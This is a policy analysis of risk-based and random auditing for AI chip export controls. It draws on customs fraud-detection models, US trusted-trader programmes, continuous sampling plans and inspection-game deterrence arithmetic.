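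The test was also flawed because, for fraudulent shipments, the Nigerian database gave the values that inspectors had corrected, not those that importers had declared, so the model may have learned to recognise the corrections. Kim and colleagues cut these values by 40 percent to imitate the original declarations, and the hit rate stayed above 92 percent. That is reassuring, but cutting every value by the same factor leaves the ratio of tax to value unchanged. The test also left out smuggled goods that were never declared, which are the nearest equivalent to an undeclared data centre.

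A trial with live data began in March 2020 at two Nigerian ports, according to WCO (2020). The plan was to compare predictions with inspection results first, then show the predictions to officers, and only then reduce the number of inspections. An audit agency could follow the same order with any new risk score.

Few customs services have inspected every shipment, as Nigeria did. In *GraphFC*, Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a service knows the outcome for only a small part of its shipments. They took data from three unnamed countries and hid 95 percent of the inspection results from the models. Their own model, GraphFC, makes the same two predictions as DATE but links shipments that share an importer or a product code, so it can learn something from uninspected shipments.

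The table gives the hit rate among the top-ranked 1 percent of shipments.

| Country | Fraud rate | DATE, all results | DATE, 5% of results | GraphFC, all results | GraphFC, 5% of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.21% | 8.1% | 4.5% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| B | 4.12% | 93.7% | 15.2% | 96.3% | 40.1% |
| C | 8.16% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 86.9% |

In country B, DATE lost almost all of its advantage over XGBoost, which reached 15.1 percent. This undercuts the WCO's claim that DATE noticeably outperforms older methods even where inspection rates are low. GraphFC did much better in country B, but in country A its main version did no better than DATE. Country A also shows that a model can do badly even with every result available, presumably because the records contain few useful clues. Nobody can know in advance which of these countries the trade in AI chips will resemble.

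### A score for chip buyers and data centres

An audit agency for AI compute could start with a few rules written by experts, as CBP did. BIS has long published "red flags" for exporters, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business, like a small bakery's order for advanced computers. Its May 2025 guidance on diverted AI chips added red flags about new customers and about data centres that lack the power to run what they order.

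There is a principled way to turn such signs into weights. For each sign, the agency estimates what share of violators show it and what share of compliant firms do, and divides the first by the second. If 40 percent of violators and 10 percent of compliant firms are newly founded, the ratio is 4, and learning that a firm is new multiplies the odds of a violation by 4. If one point stands for a doubling of the odds, this sign is worth 2 points. Adding points is then the same as multiplying ratios:

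odds of a violation = starting odds × 2^(total points)

With a base rate of 2 percent, the starting odds are 1 to 49. A site with 4 points has odds of 16 to 49, which is a probability of about 25 percent.

The points in the next table are illustrative judgements, because nobody has measured these ratios for chip smuggling.

| Warning sign | Where an auditor would check | Evidence behind it | Points |
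|---|---|---|---|
| New company | Company register, past orders | Expert opinion on shell companies; weak support from customs data | 1 |
| Transit country | Export and shipping records | Prosecution in Singapore; list of five countries in the November rule | 1 |
| Order does not fit the business | Accounts, staff numbers, customer contracts | Long-standing advice to exporters, without published hit rates | 2 |
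| Too little power at the site | Grid connection, electricity bills | Engineering limits, without published hit rates | 3 |

The first sign, that an importer is new, is the only one we can compare using Kim and colleagues' data, and its effect is small. In Nigeria, 2.5 percent of shipments by new importers were fraudulent, compared with 1.6 percent for importers with more than 250 earlier shipments. Importers with between 11 and 50 earlier shipments had a slightly higher fraud rate than new ones. Kim and colleagues suspect that some importers apply for new identities to escape their records. Shell companies in the chip trade are a worry for the same reason.

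Actual cases support the second sign, but it also fits many honest firms, because Singapore and Malaysia host many lawful data centres. The cases may also reflect where investigators have looked.

The power sign should get the most weight because a false explanation for it is hard to sustain. Suppose a buyer orders 2,000 H100s for a building with a 1-megawatt connection. The chips alone would draw 1.4 megawatts, so they cannot all run there. The buyer may be waiting for a new substation. An auditor can confirm this with the grid operator and record it as an articulable reason for a waiver. The sign would not catch a smuggler who rents space in a data centre with enough power and moves the chips out later.

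Suppose the agency flags any site that scores 4 points or more. If the buyer of those 2,000 chips is a year-old furniture wholesaler in Malaysia, it shows all four signs and scores 7 points. A new Malaysian cloud company with ample power and genuine customers scores 2 points, and the agency does not flag it.

The formula assumes that the signs are independent, so the 72 percent chance of a violation it gives for 7 points is too high. A shell company is likely to be new and to place an order that does not fit its business, so counting both signs partly counts the same fact twice. Until there are results to check probabilities against, it is safer to use the points only to rank sites.

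### Why few confirmed cases make learned weights unreliable

There are too few known smuggling cases for an agency to replace these judgements with learned weights. In the chip trade, two cases account for most of the known smuggled volume. DATE, by comparison, learned from about 64,000 known frauds. When Singh and colleagues hid most of the results in country B, DATE's hit rate fell to 15 percent, even though the models still had up to 3,000 frauds to learn from.

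Suppose an agency has confirmed 20 violators, and 6 of them were new companies. The best estimate is that 30 percent of violators are new, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. If 15 percent of compliant buyers are new, the ratio of the two shares could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.6, so the agency would not know whether to add or subtract points for a new company. With 2,000 confirmed violators and the same percentages, the ratio would be between about 1.9 and 2.1.

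More cases would not remove the bias in how investigators found them. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a paper on insurance claims, points out that insurers observe fraud only in the claims they investigate. A model trained on those claims can keep making the same errors even as more claims are added. If most known chip cases involve Singapore because investigators concentrated on it, auditors who follow a learned score will return to Singapore and find more cases that seem to confirm the score. Singh and colleagues chose at random which results to keep, so their tests avoid this problem and probably overstate how well the models would perform in practice.

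Agencies could pool what they know. *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection* describes a system in which customs services exchange learned patterns of fraud without sharing their trade records. In tests on more than 8 million import declarations, the shared patterns improved detection by as much as 2 to 11 times. Export control agencies would gain less, because they often pursue the same few smuggling networks and would be pooling the same cases.

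An agency can also look for unusual sites without using confirmed cases. In the Nigerian test, this approach had a hit rate of 5.6 percent, compared with the 2.2 percent expected from random selection. It could suggest sites for officials to look into, but it is much too weak to replace expert rules.

### A worked example with 1,000 sites

Suppose again that 20 of a country's 1,000 data centres break the rules. A score flags 60 percent of the violators, which is 12 sites, and 5 percent of the 980 compliant sites, which is 49. Auditors visit all 61. If every visit to a violator uncovers the violation, the hit rate is 12 out of 61, or about 20 percent. If the auditors had chosen 61 sites at random, they would have found 1.2 violators on average, a hit rate of 2 percent.

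The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the score and the height of the threshold.

| How auditors choose | Sites visited | Violators found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | 61 | 1.2 | 2% |
| Score flags 60% of violators, 5% of others | 61 | 12 | 20% |
| Score flags 60% of violators, 10% of others | 110 | 12 | 11% |
| Lower threshold: 80% of violators, 20% of others | 212 | 16 | 7.5% |
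| CBP's rates from 2011–12: 6.3% and 3.6% | 37 | 1.3 | 3.4% |

A small rise in the false positive rate adds many visits because there are so many compliant sites. When the rate goes from 5 to 10 percent, auditors have to make 49 more visits and find no more violators. Lowering the threshold does find 4 more violators, but it requires 151 more visits.

The rates of 60 and 5 percent are assumed, and they are optimistic for a new agency. In country B, with most results hidden, DATE caught 11.5 percent of the fraud by flagging 5 percent of shipments, and GraphFC caught 40.5 percent by flagging the same share. Even CBP, with years of experience, had rates barely better than random selection, although its stand-in threats make this comparison rough.

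Even the good score leaves 8 of the 20 violators among the 939 unflagged sites, where a random visit has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching one. If the agency visits only flagged sites and doesn't change the score, those 8 can keep violating the rules indefinitely, and each year without a recorded violation will make them look safer. CBP lets officers examine low-scoring shipments on their own judgement. An audit agency would likewise need to reserve some visits for low-scoring sites that its inspectors choose, and some for sites chosen at random.

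## Checking firms with good records less often

CBP lowers the risk scores of firms it has vetted, so they get fewer inspections and officers have more time for firms they know less about. In return, the vetted firms commit to security measures. Customs services call this kind of scheme a trusted-trader programme.

The American scheme is the voluntary Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which began in November 2001. In August 2025 it had almost 11,000 members, including importers, trucking firms, customs brokers and shipping lines. Members accounted for just over half of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

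### What members give and what they get

A firm applies by sending CBP documents that show how it meets the programme's minimum security criteria. It must, for instance, have written procedures for container seals and for screening its business partners. If CBP's specialists accept the application, the firm becomes conditionally eligible for benefits. By law, the specialists should then visit the firm within a year to validate its practices, and repeat the validation at least every four years.

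Vetting on this scale takes a lot of work. A four-year cycle for 11,000 members means about 2,750 validations a year. CBP had 157 people on the programme in July 2025 and a budget of $40.5 million, or about $3,700 per member. It saves some of this work by accepting validations from some foreign customs services, and in 2016 it had such agreements with 11 governments or blocs, including Singapore and the European Union. An agency that audits AI compute could do the same by accepting an ally's vetting of a data centre.

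Importers start in tier 1, move to tier 2 after validation, and reach tier 3 if their security exceeds the minimum. Each step up can lower their risk score further. Inspections are also less disruptive for members. CBP moves their containers to the front of the queue where it can. Some validated importers may also take the rest of a shipment to their own premises while officers examine one container, which could have helped the glass importer whose nine containers were held up by one inspection.

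### Whether the programme delivered

Auditors have repeatedly found weaknesses in how CBP manages validation. Grover (2016), in *Maritime Security*, told Congress that in 2008 CBP had no systematic way to ensure that members acted on validation findings, a problem it has since fixed. In 2017 GAO reported that a new data system had changed some members' certification dates, so each specialist had to check 80 to 100 members' files by hand to work out who was due for a visit. Field offices each tracked completed validations differently. CBP has since acted on GAO's recommendations.

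The criteria also went out of date. The law requires CBP to review them every year, but in January 2026 GAO reported that the 2020 update was the first since 2001. So until 2020, CBP was still validating members against its original criteria.

It is unclear whether members received fewer examinations. CBP advertised that tier 2 members were about 3.5 times less likely than non-members to undergo a security examination, and tier 3 members 9 times less likely. When GAO analysed CBP's data for 2011 to 2015, members did not consistently have lower examination rates than non-members, nor did tier 2 members consistently have lower rates than tier 1 members. CBP officials were surprised, investigated and found apparent errors in the data or the formulas. GAO concluded that nobody could determine from these data how much members had benefited.

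The missing examination rates also make it hard to judge how honest the members are. If officers examine a firm's cargo one-ninth as often, they will find about one-ninth as many violations even if the firm smuggles just as much as others. From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, CBP linked 480 members, about 4 percent of all members, to some 2,200 security incidents such as drug seizures. Members bring in half of all imports, but these were only about 1 percent of all incidents in the cargo supply chain. However, 81 percent of all incidents involved express parcel carriers, and leaving those out could raise the members' share to as much as 5 percent. The count also omits incidents that members reported themselves or that field offices identified.

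CBP rarely followed up on the incidents it did record. Its guidance called for an analysis after every incident involving a member, but staff carried out only 35. GAO describes an air carrier that CBP linked to a seizure of prescription medication in September 2021. CBP decided not to investigate and did not record why. It linked the carrier to 37 more incidents before suspending it in October 2023. The carrier kept its benefits for two years after the first seizure because CBP had no clear criteria for taking them away. CBP reinstated the carrier in April 2024 and linked it to another 76 incidents by the end of September, though part of that increase may come from CBP's decision around that time to record more kinds of incident.

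### Earning trust through inspection results

Australia's agriculture department uses a stricter rule for some imported plant products, which can carry pests. The importer's own inspection results determine how often officers inspect its goods. The rule is a continuous sampling plan, a method that Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories proposed in 1943 for factory production lines. It has three steps:

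1. Inspect every consignment until a set number in a row have passed.
2. After that, inspect a fixed fraction of consignments, chosen by lot.
3. If a consignment fails, go back to step 1.

Suppose the run is 10 and the fraction is 25 percent. An importer that always complies has its first 10 consignments inspected, then one in four. An importer with occasional violations keeps falling back to full inspection. If *p* is the share of its consignments that are in violation and inspectors never miss one, the averages are:

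consignments under full inspection, each time = (1 − (1 − *p*)^10) / (*p* × (1 − *p*)^10)

consignments under reduced inspection, each time = 1 / (0.25 × *p*)

For *p* = 2 percent, these are about 11 and 200. Inspectors check all 11 and a quarter of the 200, for a total of 61 out of 211.

| Consignments in violation | Average wait for reduced inspection | Share inspected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
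| None | 10 consignments | 25% |
| 2% | 11 consignments | 29% |
| 10% | 19 consignments | 49% |
| 30% | 115 consignments | 92% |

The plan therefore moves inspections towards bad importers without anyone judging their paperwork. It would also have put the American air carrier back under full inspection after the first seizure. That may be too harsh for a carrier that handles thousands of other people's packages, since one bad package in a thousand would keep bringing full inspection back. Quality engineers have a milder version for such cases. One failure leads to a few extra inspections, and full inspection returns only if a second failure follows soon afterwards.

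### How long a firm that turns bad goes unnoticed

Suppose an importer earns reduced inspection and then puts contraband in every consignment. Each one has a 25 percent chance of inspection, so on average three get through before officers catch one. If the importer ships once a month, it will go unnoticed for about four months on average, but it has about a 4 percent chance (0.75^11) of still being undetected after 11 months.

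A more careful smuggler would mix good consignments with bad.

| Consignments with contraband | Average number shipped up to the first catch | Bad ones that get through first, on average | Number shipped for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 3 | 59 |
| 1 in 20 | 80 | 3 | 239 |

Mixing good consignments with bad ones delays detection, but it gets no more contraband through. In every row of the table, an average of three bad consignments get through before one is caught, because each bad one has the same 25 percent chance of being inspected. If inspectors miss one violation in five, the average rises to four.

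The plan is less good at deciding which importers to trust initially. An importer with violations in 10 percent of its consignments has a 35 percent chance of passing its first 10 inspections. Requiring 100 passes in a row instead would almost always expose such an importer, but honest importers would then wait ten times as long to be inspected less often.

### Adapting the plan to chips

For chips, "a consignment" needs a careful definition. If it means an annual visit to a data centre, an operator would need ten years to qualify for a reduced rate of checks. If it means a delivery, a cloud company with 40 deliveries a year would qualify in three months and then face about 10 checks a year. A buyer with two orders a year would wait five years. The reduced rate would go mainly to large, regular buyers, and shell companies set up for a single order would never qualify.

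Checks at delivery would miss later resale, which is how Grunewald and Fist think most chip smuggling happens. Auditors could instead check six months after each delivery whether the buyer still has the chips, and count the delivery as a pass only if it does.

A smuggler could also exploit order size by placing ten orders of eight chips each, passing every check, and then ordering 5,000 chips with a 75 percent chance that nobody inspects them. The agency can prevent this by counting chips instead of orders towards the run, and by always checking any order much larger than the buyer's earlier ones.

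### Exemptions for trusted chip recipients

The US has already relaxed licensing for some recipients of AI chips. Three arrangements differ a good deal in what they demand.

| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What the US gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user status for data centres (2024) | Data centres that BIS has vetted | Security standards, periodic reports, site visits and an assurance from the host government |
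| Exclusion in the rule of November 2026 | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, in five countries | Reports on the chips, filed by the exporter |
| Approval for the United Arab Emirates (July 2026) | The UAE government and certain companies | Investment in US AI infrastructure and a commitment to prevent diversion |

Validated end-user status is the closest of the three to CTPAT. BIS opened it to data centres in October 2024 so that exporters could ship to "trusted end users" without applying for a licence each time. The data centre must first meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export license exception expanded*. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country must also assure the US that the technology will be safe and secure.

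The rules have been unstable since then. *New BIS License Types C76* describes a national version of the status, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for chips. To qualify, an operator had to own its computing capacity and pass a review by several agencies. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the bureau also ended validated end-user status for foreign-owned chip factories in China. It said it did so because the status put their competitors at a disadvantage, not because they had broken the rules. Companies have less reason to pay for better security if they can lose their status even when they follow the rules.

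The exporters' reports would help auditors build a list of chips. The November exclusion depends on where a company has its headquarters, but having a US parent company doesn't guarantee that staff at a Malaysian data centre know who is renting its servers.

Going by BIS's announcement, the UAE arrangement requires the least of individual recipients. The announcement mentions matching investments in the US and cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion as a reason for upgrading its general export status. It does not mention audits or reports by the companies that receive the chips. Investment may be a reasonable condition for market access, but it gives an auditor no information about where the chips are. By comparison, a Chinese company that wants H200s under the January 2026 policy must show that it has export compliance procedures and screens its customers.

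### Should large cloud companies get fewer checks?

A few large cloud companies probably hold most of the AI chips that an audit programme would cover. They depend on future chip supplies and have a lot to lose from a violation, so audits of them will probably find little. The case for visiting them less often is that auditors could visit riskier sites instead.

The benefit of checking firms with good records less often depends on how auditors choose sites. Suppose 1,000 data centres hold 1 million chips. Five large cloud companies have 700,000 of the chips at 100 sites, and the other 900 sites have 300,000. All 20 violators are among the 900. If auditors pick 50 sites at random, with each site equally likely to be picked, they can expect to visit 1.0 violators, and exempting the large companies raises that only to 1.1. If they instead pick sites in proportion to the number of chips each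 holds, 35 of the 50 visits go to the large companies and they can expect to visit only 0.3 violators. Exempting the large companies would then more than triple the expected number of violators visited.

But the example assumes that no large company breaks the rules. The five large companies average 140,000 chips each. If one diverted 5 percent of its chips, that would be 7,000, more than the 20 small violators own combined.

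Established firms sometimes break export rules. Applied Materials, a leading maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for shipping $126 million of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. It must now audit its export compliance programme several times and certify the results to BIS every year. A continuous sampling plan also returns to closer checks after a failure, but here they came about four years after the shipments. Bosch sold sensors and software to Huawei without the required licence for four years before disclosing the sales itself.

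If smugglers know that officials never visit exempt companies, they also have a reason to bribe an employee at one, buy a subsidiary, or rent the chips through a front company. Some smugglers may already work at reputable firms, as the prosecution of Super Micro employees suggests. In CTPAT, air and sea carriers made up less than 1 percent of members but accounted for 61 percent of members' involvement in incidents. Carriers move enormous volumes of other people's goods, much as cloud companies run other people's software, so smugglers can use them even when they are honest.

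A minimum inspection rate for large companies need not cost much. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that importers hire private auditors accredited by BIS. He estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' price. A company with 140,000 chips would get about 10 inspections a month for $350,000 a year.

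An agency could set the minimum inspection rate by deciding how many chips it is willing to lose, on average, before it catches a trusted firm that has turned bad. Under a continuous sampling plan that inspects a fraction *f* of deliveries, an average of (1 − *f*) / *f* bad deliveries get through before auditors catch one. If the limit is 1,000 chips, auditors would have to check 2 percent of deliveries for a buyer that receives 20 chips at a time, 9 percent for deliveries of 100 chips, and 50 percent for deliveries of 1,000. The largest companies would therefore need the highest minimum rate, even if their records are good.

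Checking half of a large company's deliveries in person would be burdensome, but many of the checks could be remote. CTPAT members' containers still pass through radiation detectors at US ports like everyone else's. A trusted cloud company could likewise earn fewer visits while its chips still went through the same location checks as other buyers' chips.

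## Reserving a share of inspections for chance

Auditors who follow risk scores visit sites that resemble past violators, and under trusted-trader programmes they visit firms with good records less often. A violator that looks harmless may therefore never be visited. An agency can close this gap by choosing some sites at random, whatever their scores. These visits are its random share.

Random inspections measure how common violations are, turn up kinds of violation that the score misses, and deter people who have learned to look harmless. They are a poor way to catch violators directly. Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, showed that an inspector who checks a given share of cases at random catches about that share of the frauds. With 50 random visits among 1,000 data centres, an inspector would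 reach about one of the 20 violators, while well-informed auditors in the earlier example reached ten.

### Random examinations at US ports

An agency that inspects only suspicious shipments cannot work out the base rate, because it has no findings from the rest. In February 2004 GAO recommended that CBP run a random sampling programme whose inspections nobody could waive. CBP's Compliance Measurement Program picks shipments at random from the entry documents that importers file, and GAO judged its sampling statistically valid. But for several years CBP could not use the programme to test its risk score. In 2006 it still had no automated way to compare random examinations with targeted ones, and it did not introduce a system for recording examination findings until 2008.

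The US Department of Agriculture has a similar programme for plant pests, with more detailed public rules. According to USDA's *AQIM Program Fiscal Year Summary Report* for 2025, inspectors at each of 19 seaports draw two containers a week, or about 2,000 a year in total, to check for infested wood packaging such as pallets and crates. Inspectors had to treat, destroy or return something in 2 percent of these inspections in fiscal year 2025, and in 3 percent in each of the three years before. For fresh produce and cut flowers arriving by sea, the rate rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 8 percent in 2024, then fell to 3 percent in 2025. If the eight ports involved met their quotas, they inspected about 830 containers a year, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that drop.

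Two of the department's rules would suit an audit of AI compute. If a container in the wood packaging sample holds no wood, inspectors must keep it in the sample and record a negative result. Swapping it for a container with wood would make infested packaging look more common than it is. Likewise, an auditor who draws a data centre and finds it closed should keep it in the sample. Inspectors must also completely search every box they select from a produce shipment, because a careless search would make the measured rate too low.

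The programme has weaknesses too. Each port draws two containers regardless of its traffic, so a simple national average gives quiet ports too much weight. Random sampling is also easy to interrupt. At six crossings on the Mexican border, officials suspended random cargo checks in 2018 to test another method. The trial has ended, but the suspension was still in force in fiscal year 2025.

### What a run of clean checks proves

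If a share *r* of all sites is in violation, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance is 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean random checks an auditor can be 95 percent confident that *r* is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, for example, probably fewer than 1 percent of sites are in violation.

The rule assumes that inspectors never miss a violation. If they notice only 80 percent of violations, the limit becomes 3/(0.8 × *n*), and 300 clean checks rule out only base rates above 1.25 percent.

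The precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the population, unless the auditors check a large share of it. The table uses the 11.6 million shipments that reached the US by sea in a typical year and an imaginary country with 300 data centres. The figures for data centres allow for the small population.

| What the agency checks | Random checks, all clean | Share of the population checked | Violators there could still be |
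|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6 million shipments | 30,000 | 0.3% | 1,160 (0.01%) |
| 300 data centres | 10 | 3% | 76 (25%) |
| 300 data centres | 50 | 17% | 15 (5%) |
| 300 data centres | 150 | 50% | 4 (1.3%) |

A customs service can estimate the base rate precisely by inspecting a tiny fraction of its shipments at random. A data centre programme that draws ten sites a year would learn almost nothing about that rate, and would have to visit half the country's sites to estimate it to within about 1 percent.

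Auditors can learn more from a small number of random inspections by pooling results across years. Ten clean visits a year for five years provide about as much evidence as 50 in one year, provided the base rate stays roughly constant. Auditors can also select individual chips at random and check them remotely, which allows far more checks for the same money. But diverted chips tend to come in batches, so checking 300 chips at three sites provides more evidence about those sites than about the country.

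Even customs services cannot measure very rare violations through random checks. If a dozen containers a year held a terrorist weapon, 30,000 random checks would almost certainly find none of them.

### Experiments with scores that learn

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, tested how much harm comes from training a scoring model only on the inspections it selected. They used several years of import records from three unnamed African countries, M, N and T, which had inspected nearly every shipment. They replayed the records week by week and gave the model outcomes only for the shipments it had selected. They started with an inspection rate of 100 percent and cut it by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10 percent.

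In one version, DATE, the model from the Nigerian tests, chose every inspection. In the other, it chose 90 percent and the rest were chosen at random. The table gives the extra duty collected in each version as a share of the maximum possible from the same number of inspections.

| Country | Fraud rate | DATE alone | DATE with 10% random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 60% | 62% |
| N | 4.1% | 83% | 84% |
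| T | 8.2% | 16% | 57% |

Random picks made little difference in M and N but more than tripled the revenue in T, where trade had changed during the period. For example, most imports of one group of goods used to come from two countries, but a third replaced them from 2017. DATE alone kept returning to the same importers, selecting about 411,000 items from only 1,392 of them. In a mixed version, some 41,000 exploratory checks reached 8,744 importers, and training on the results led the model to target 7,944 importers.

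One importer in the records had brought in 59 shipments since 2015 without an inspection, and eight of them were fraudulent. An exploratory check caught a fraud in August 2017, and the model then flagged the importer's later, larger frauds. Kim and colleagues counted 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional fraud. Used on its own, DATE selected only 74 of them for inspection.

Country T is probably country C in the tests by Singh and colleagues, since the two countries' fraud rates match to two decimal places. In those tests, DATE did well with only 5 percent of the inspection results, but those were chosen at random, whereas here it learned only from inspections it had selected. The two tests use different measures, but the contrast suggests that how an agency selects its cases can matter more than how many it has.

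More sophisticated ways of exploring added little. Picking shipments that the model was unsure about and that differed from one another raised the result in country T from 57 to 58 percent. Kim and colleagues advise customs services to start with simple random picks.

### How much exploration was best

Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, looked for the best share of inspections to choose at random. They added a fourth African country and used XGBoost, the standard decision-tree method, for scoring. They tried shares from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten points. The inspection rate was 10 percent, except in country M, where it was 2 percent.

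The table shows hit rates over the last six months, as a share of the highest possible hit rate. The last column is for a method that adjusts the share of inspections chosen at random over time.

| Country | Best random share | Score alone | With best share | With adjustable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0% | 96% | 96% | 87% |
| N | 0% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| Fourth country | 20% | 26% | 30% | 30% |
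| T | 10% | 10% | 45% | 39% |

By the end of the test in country T, the score alone did no better than picking shipments at random. In the fourth country, the score alone performed better until 2018, so an agency that judged random checks by their first two years would have dropped them too early.

The adjustable method first compares new declarations with those of the previous four weeks to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much trade has changed. It then chooses what share of inspections to make at random, staying within 25 percentage points of that measure and favouring shares that have recently produced high hit rates. In the fourth country the measure jumped from about 0.05 to 0.2 in 2018, just when random checks began to help. But the measure was also about 0.15 in country M, where random checks did not help, so it is only a rough guide to when they are useful.

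The two teams found different best shares even for the same country. Kim and colleagues got their best result in country T with 30 percent exploration, measured at week 120, and in country M with 1 percent. The teams' different models and time periods may explain the disagreement. Together the experiments support a share between zero and 30 percent, and they show that choosing zero when trade is changing hurts results far more than choosing 10 percent when trade is stable.

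These experiments replay old records, so the importers could not react to the inspections. Some evidence on fraudsters who do react comes from *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, which describes a simulator where fraudsters change their behaviour to avoid detection. A method that set aside some investigations for exploration did better than commonly used models trained on past data, especially when fraud patterns shifted.

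The small number of checks is a bigger obstacle to applying this to AI compute. In country T, a 10 percent share meant about 160 exploratory checks a week. An audit programme with 20 random visits a year would need eight years to make that many. It could still learn from what it found at individual sites, but its score would improve far more slowly.

### Why the likeliest case can be uninformative

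A simpler simulation in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* shows how always picking the case most likely to be fraud can leave errors in a score uncorrected. Each insurance claim has two features that make fraud more likely, and the investigator has to learn how much weight to give each one. The true weights are 1 and 1, but the investigator starts out believing they are 2 and 1.

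An investigator who always picks the claim most likely to be fraudulent keeps examining claims with both features at their maximum. The investigator can learn the sum of the two features' weights from those claims, but not each weight. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the estimates settled on wrong values. When the investigator instead chose claims at random, giving likelier frauds a higher chance of selection, the estimates settled on the right ones. This evidence comes from one simulated setting, and the paper offers only a conjecture, not a general proof, about when a selection method will learn correctly.

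Chip auditors could run into the same problem. If they visit only new companies in Malaysia, they can learn how often those companies break the rules, but not whether a company's age or its location is the better warning sign. They will then not know how to score an old company in Malaysia or a new one in Brazil.

### The case for inspectors' own judgement

A field experiment in India, however, provides evidence against random inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator that inspects industrial plants for pollution. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. These plants improved their compliance only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

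The regulator concentrated its visits on plants it suspected of polluting heavily. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues built a model of the regulator's behaviour from the experiment's data. In the model, visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

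This is strong evidence against replacing judgement with a lottery, but weaker evidence against a small random share. About half of the visits to the plants in the experiment were random, far above the shares that worked best for customs. The study also measured how plants reacted to visits, not whether the regulator could use the results to choose better later. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator chose plants better than chance would but had poor information on pollution, so its choices had room to improve.

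The two settings also differ in how fast violators change. A polluting plant usually stays where it is and keeps polluting, so an inspector who knows the district can find it. A shell company can disappear after one order. An audit agency for AI compute has to deal with both lasting and short-lived targets, since data centres stay in place but resellers come and go.

### When a chance of inspection deters

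Let *G* be what a violator gains by getting away with it, *L* what they lose if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught. On average, the violation brings in:

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

This is negative, and the violation not worth committing, when:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a reseller has a server of eight H100s worth about $250,000, and a buyer in China will pay $375,000 for it, a gain of $125,000. If caught, the reseller forfeits this gain and pays a penalty of twice the sale price, or $750,000, the same ratio as in the Applied Materials settlement. The sale loses money on average only if the chance of being caught exceeds 125,000 / 875,000, or about 14 percent.

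Inspections sometimes miss violations, so the agency must inspect more often than this. The table compares the reseller with two other sellers who make the same gain, on the assumption that inspecting a violator uncovers the violation 80 percent of the time.

| Seller | Loss if caught | Chance of being caught needed | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell company with few assets | $20,000 | 86% | Over 100%, so impossible |
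| Reseller that pays the penalty | $750,000 | 14% | 18% |
| Cloud company that loses future supplies | $50 million | 0.25% | 0.3% |

A small random chance of inspection is therefore enough to deter a company with a lot to lose, but no inspection rate will deter a shell company that can close without losing much. To deter shell companies, the agency has to make them lose more when they are caught. If it inspects half of their deliveries, they have a 40 percent chance of being caught, and a loss of more than $187,500 is enough to deter them. The agency could require a deposit of that size and refund it once the buyer has shown that it still has the server.

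The formula also helps explain the Indian result. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as the average inspection elsewhere, because random visits reached fewer extreme polluters. Plants in that group were inspected twice as often at about half the cost per inspection, so their expected penalty was about the same and they had little new reason to comply.

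Deterrence also depends on what violators believe, since a reseller acts on a guess about the chance of being caught, while the formula uses the real chance. An agency can safely announce the minimum chance that any site will be visited each year, because this doesn't reveal which sites it will choose, but publishing the weights in its risk score would help smugglers keep their scores low.

### Why predictable checks move violations elsewhere

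Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which each side chooses its best response to the other. Violators will use a type of site that the agency never inspects and avoid one that it always inspects, which wastes the agency's visits. Neither fixed plan is stable, so the agency does best to inspect at random, just often enough to make violations unprofitable.

Suppose the resellers in the example can send servers through either of two countries, with 250 deliveries a year through each, and the agency can check 100 deliveries. If it checks all 100 in the first country, resellers there face a 32 percent chance of being caught, and they switch to the second country, where the chance is zero. If it draws 50 deliveries at random in each country, the chance of being caught is 16 percent in both. That is above the 14 percent needed to deter resellers, so neither route is worth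 using. The agency needs about 90 checks to deter resellers on both routes, so 60 would not be enough.

Inspections that only push violations onto another route can still be useful. If the detour through the second country costs the reseller $50,000, the gain falls to $75,000 and a 9 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter the reseller. The agency can then check fewer deliveries on the more expensive route, but it still has to check some.

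Drug traffickers seem to change their routes when checks tighten. As the authorities in Antwerp and Rotterdam tightened their checks, European police and customs services reported that traffickers were sending more cocaine through smaller ports. The evidence is imperfect, because seizures depend on where officers look as well as where traffickers go.

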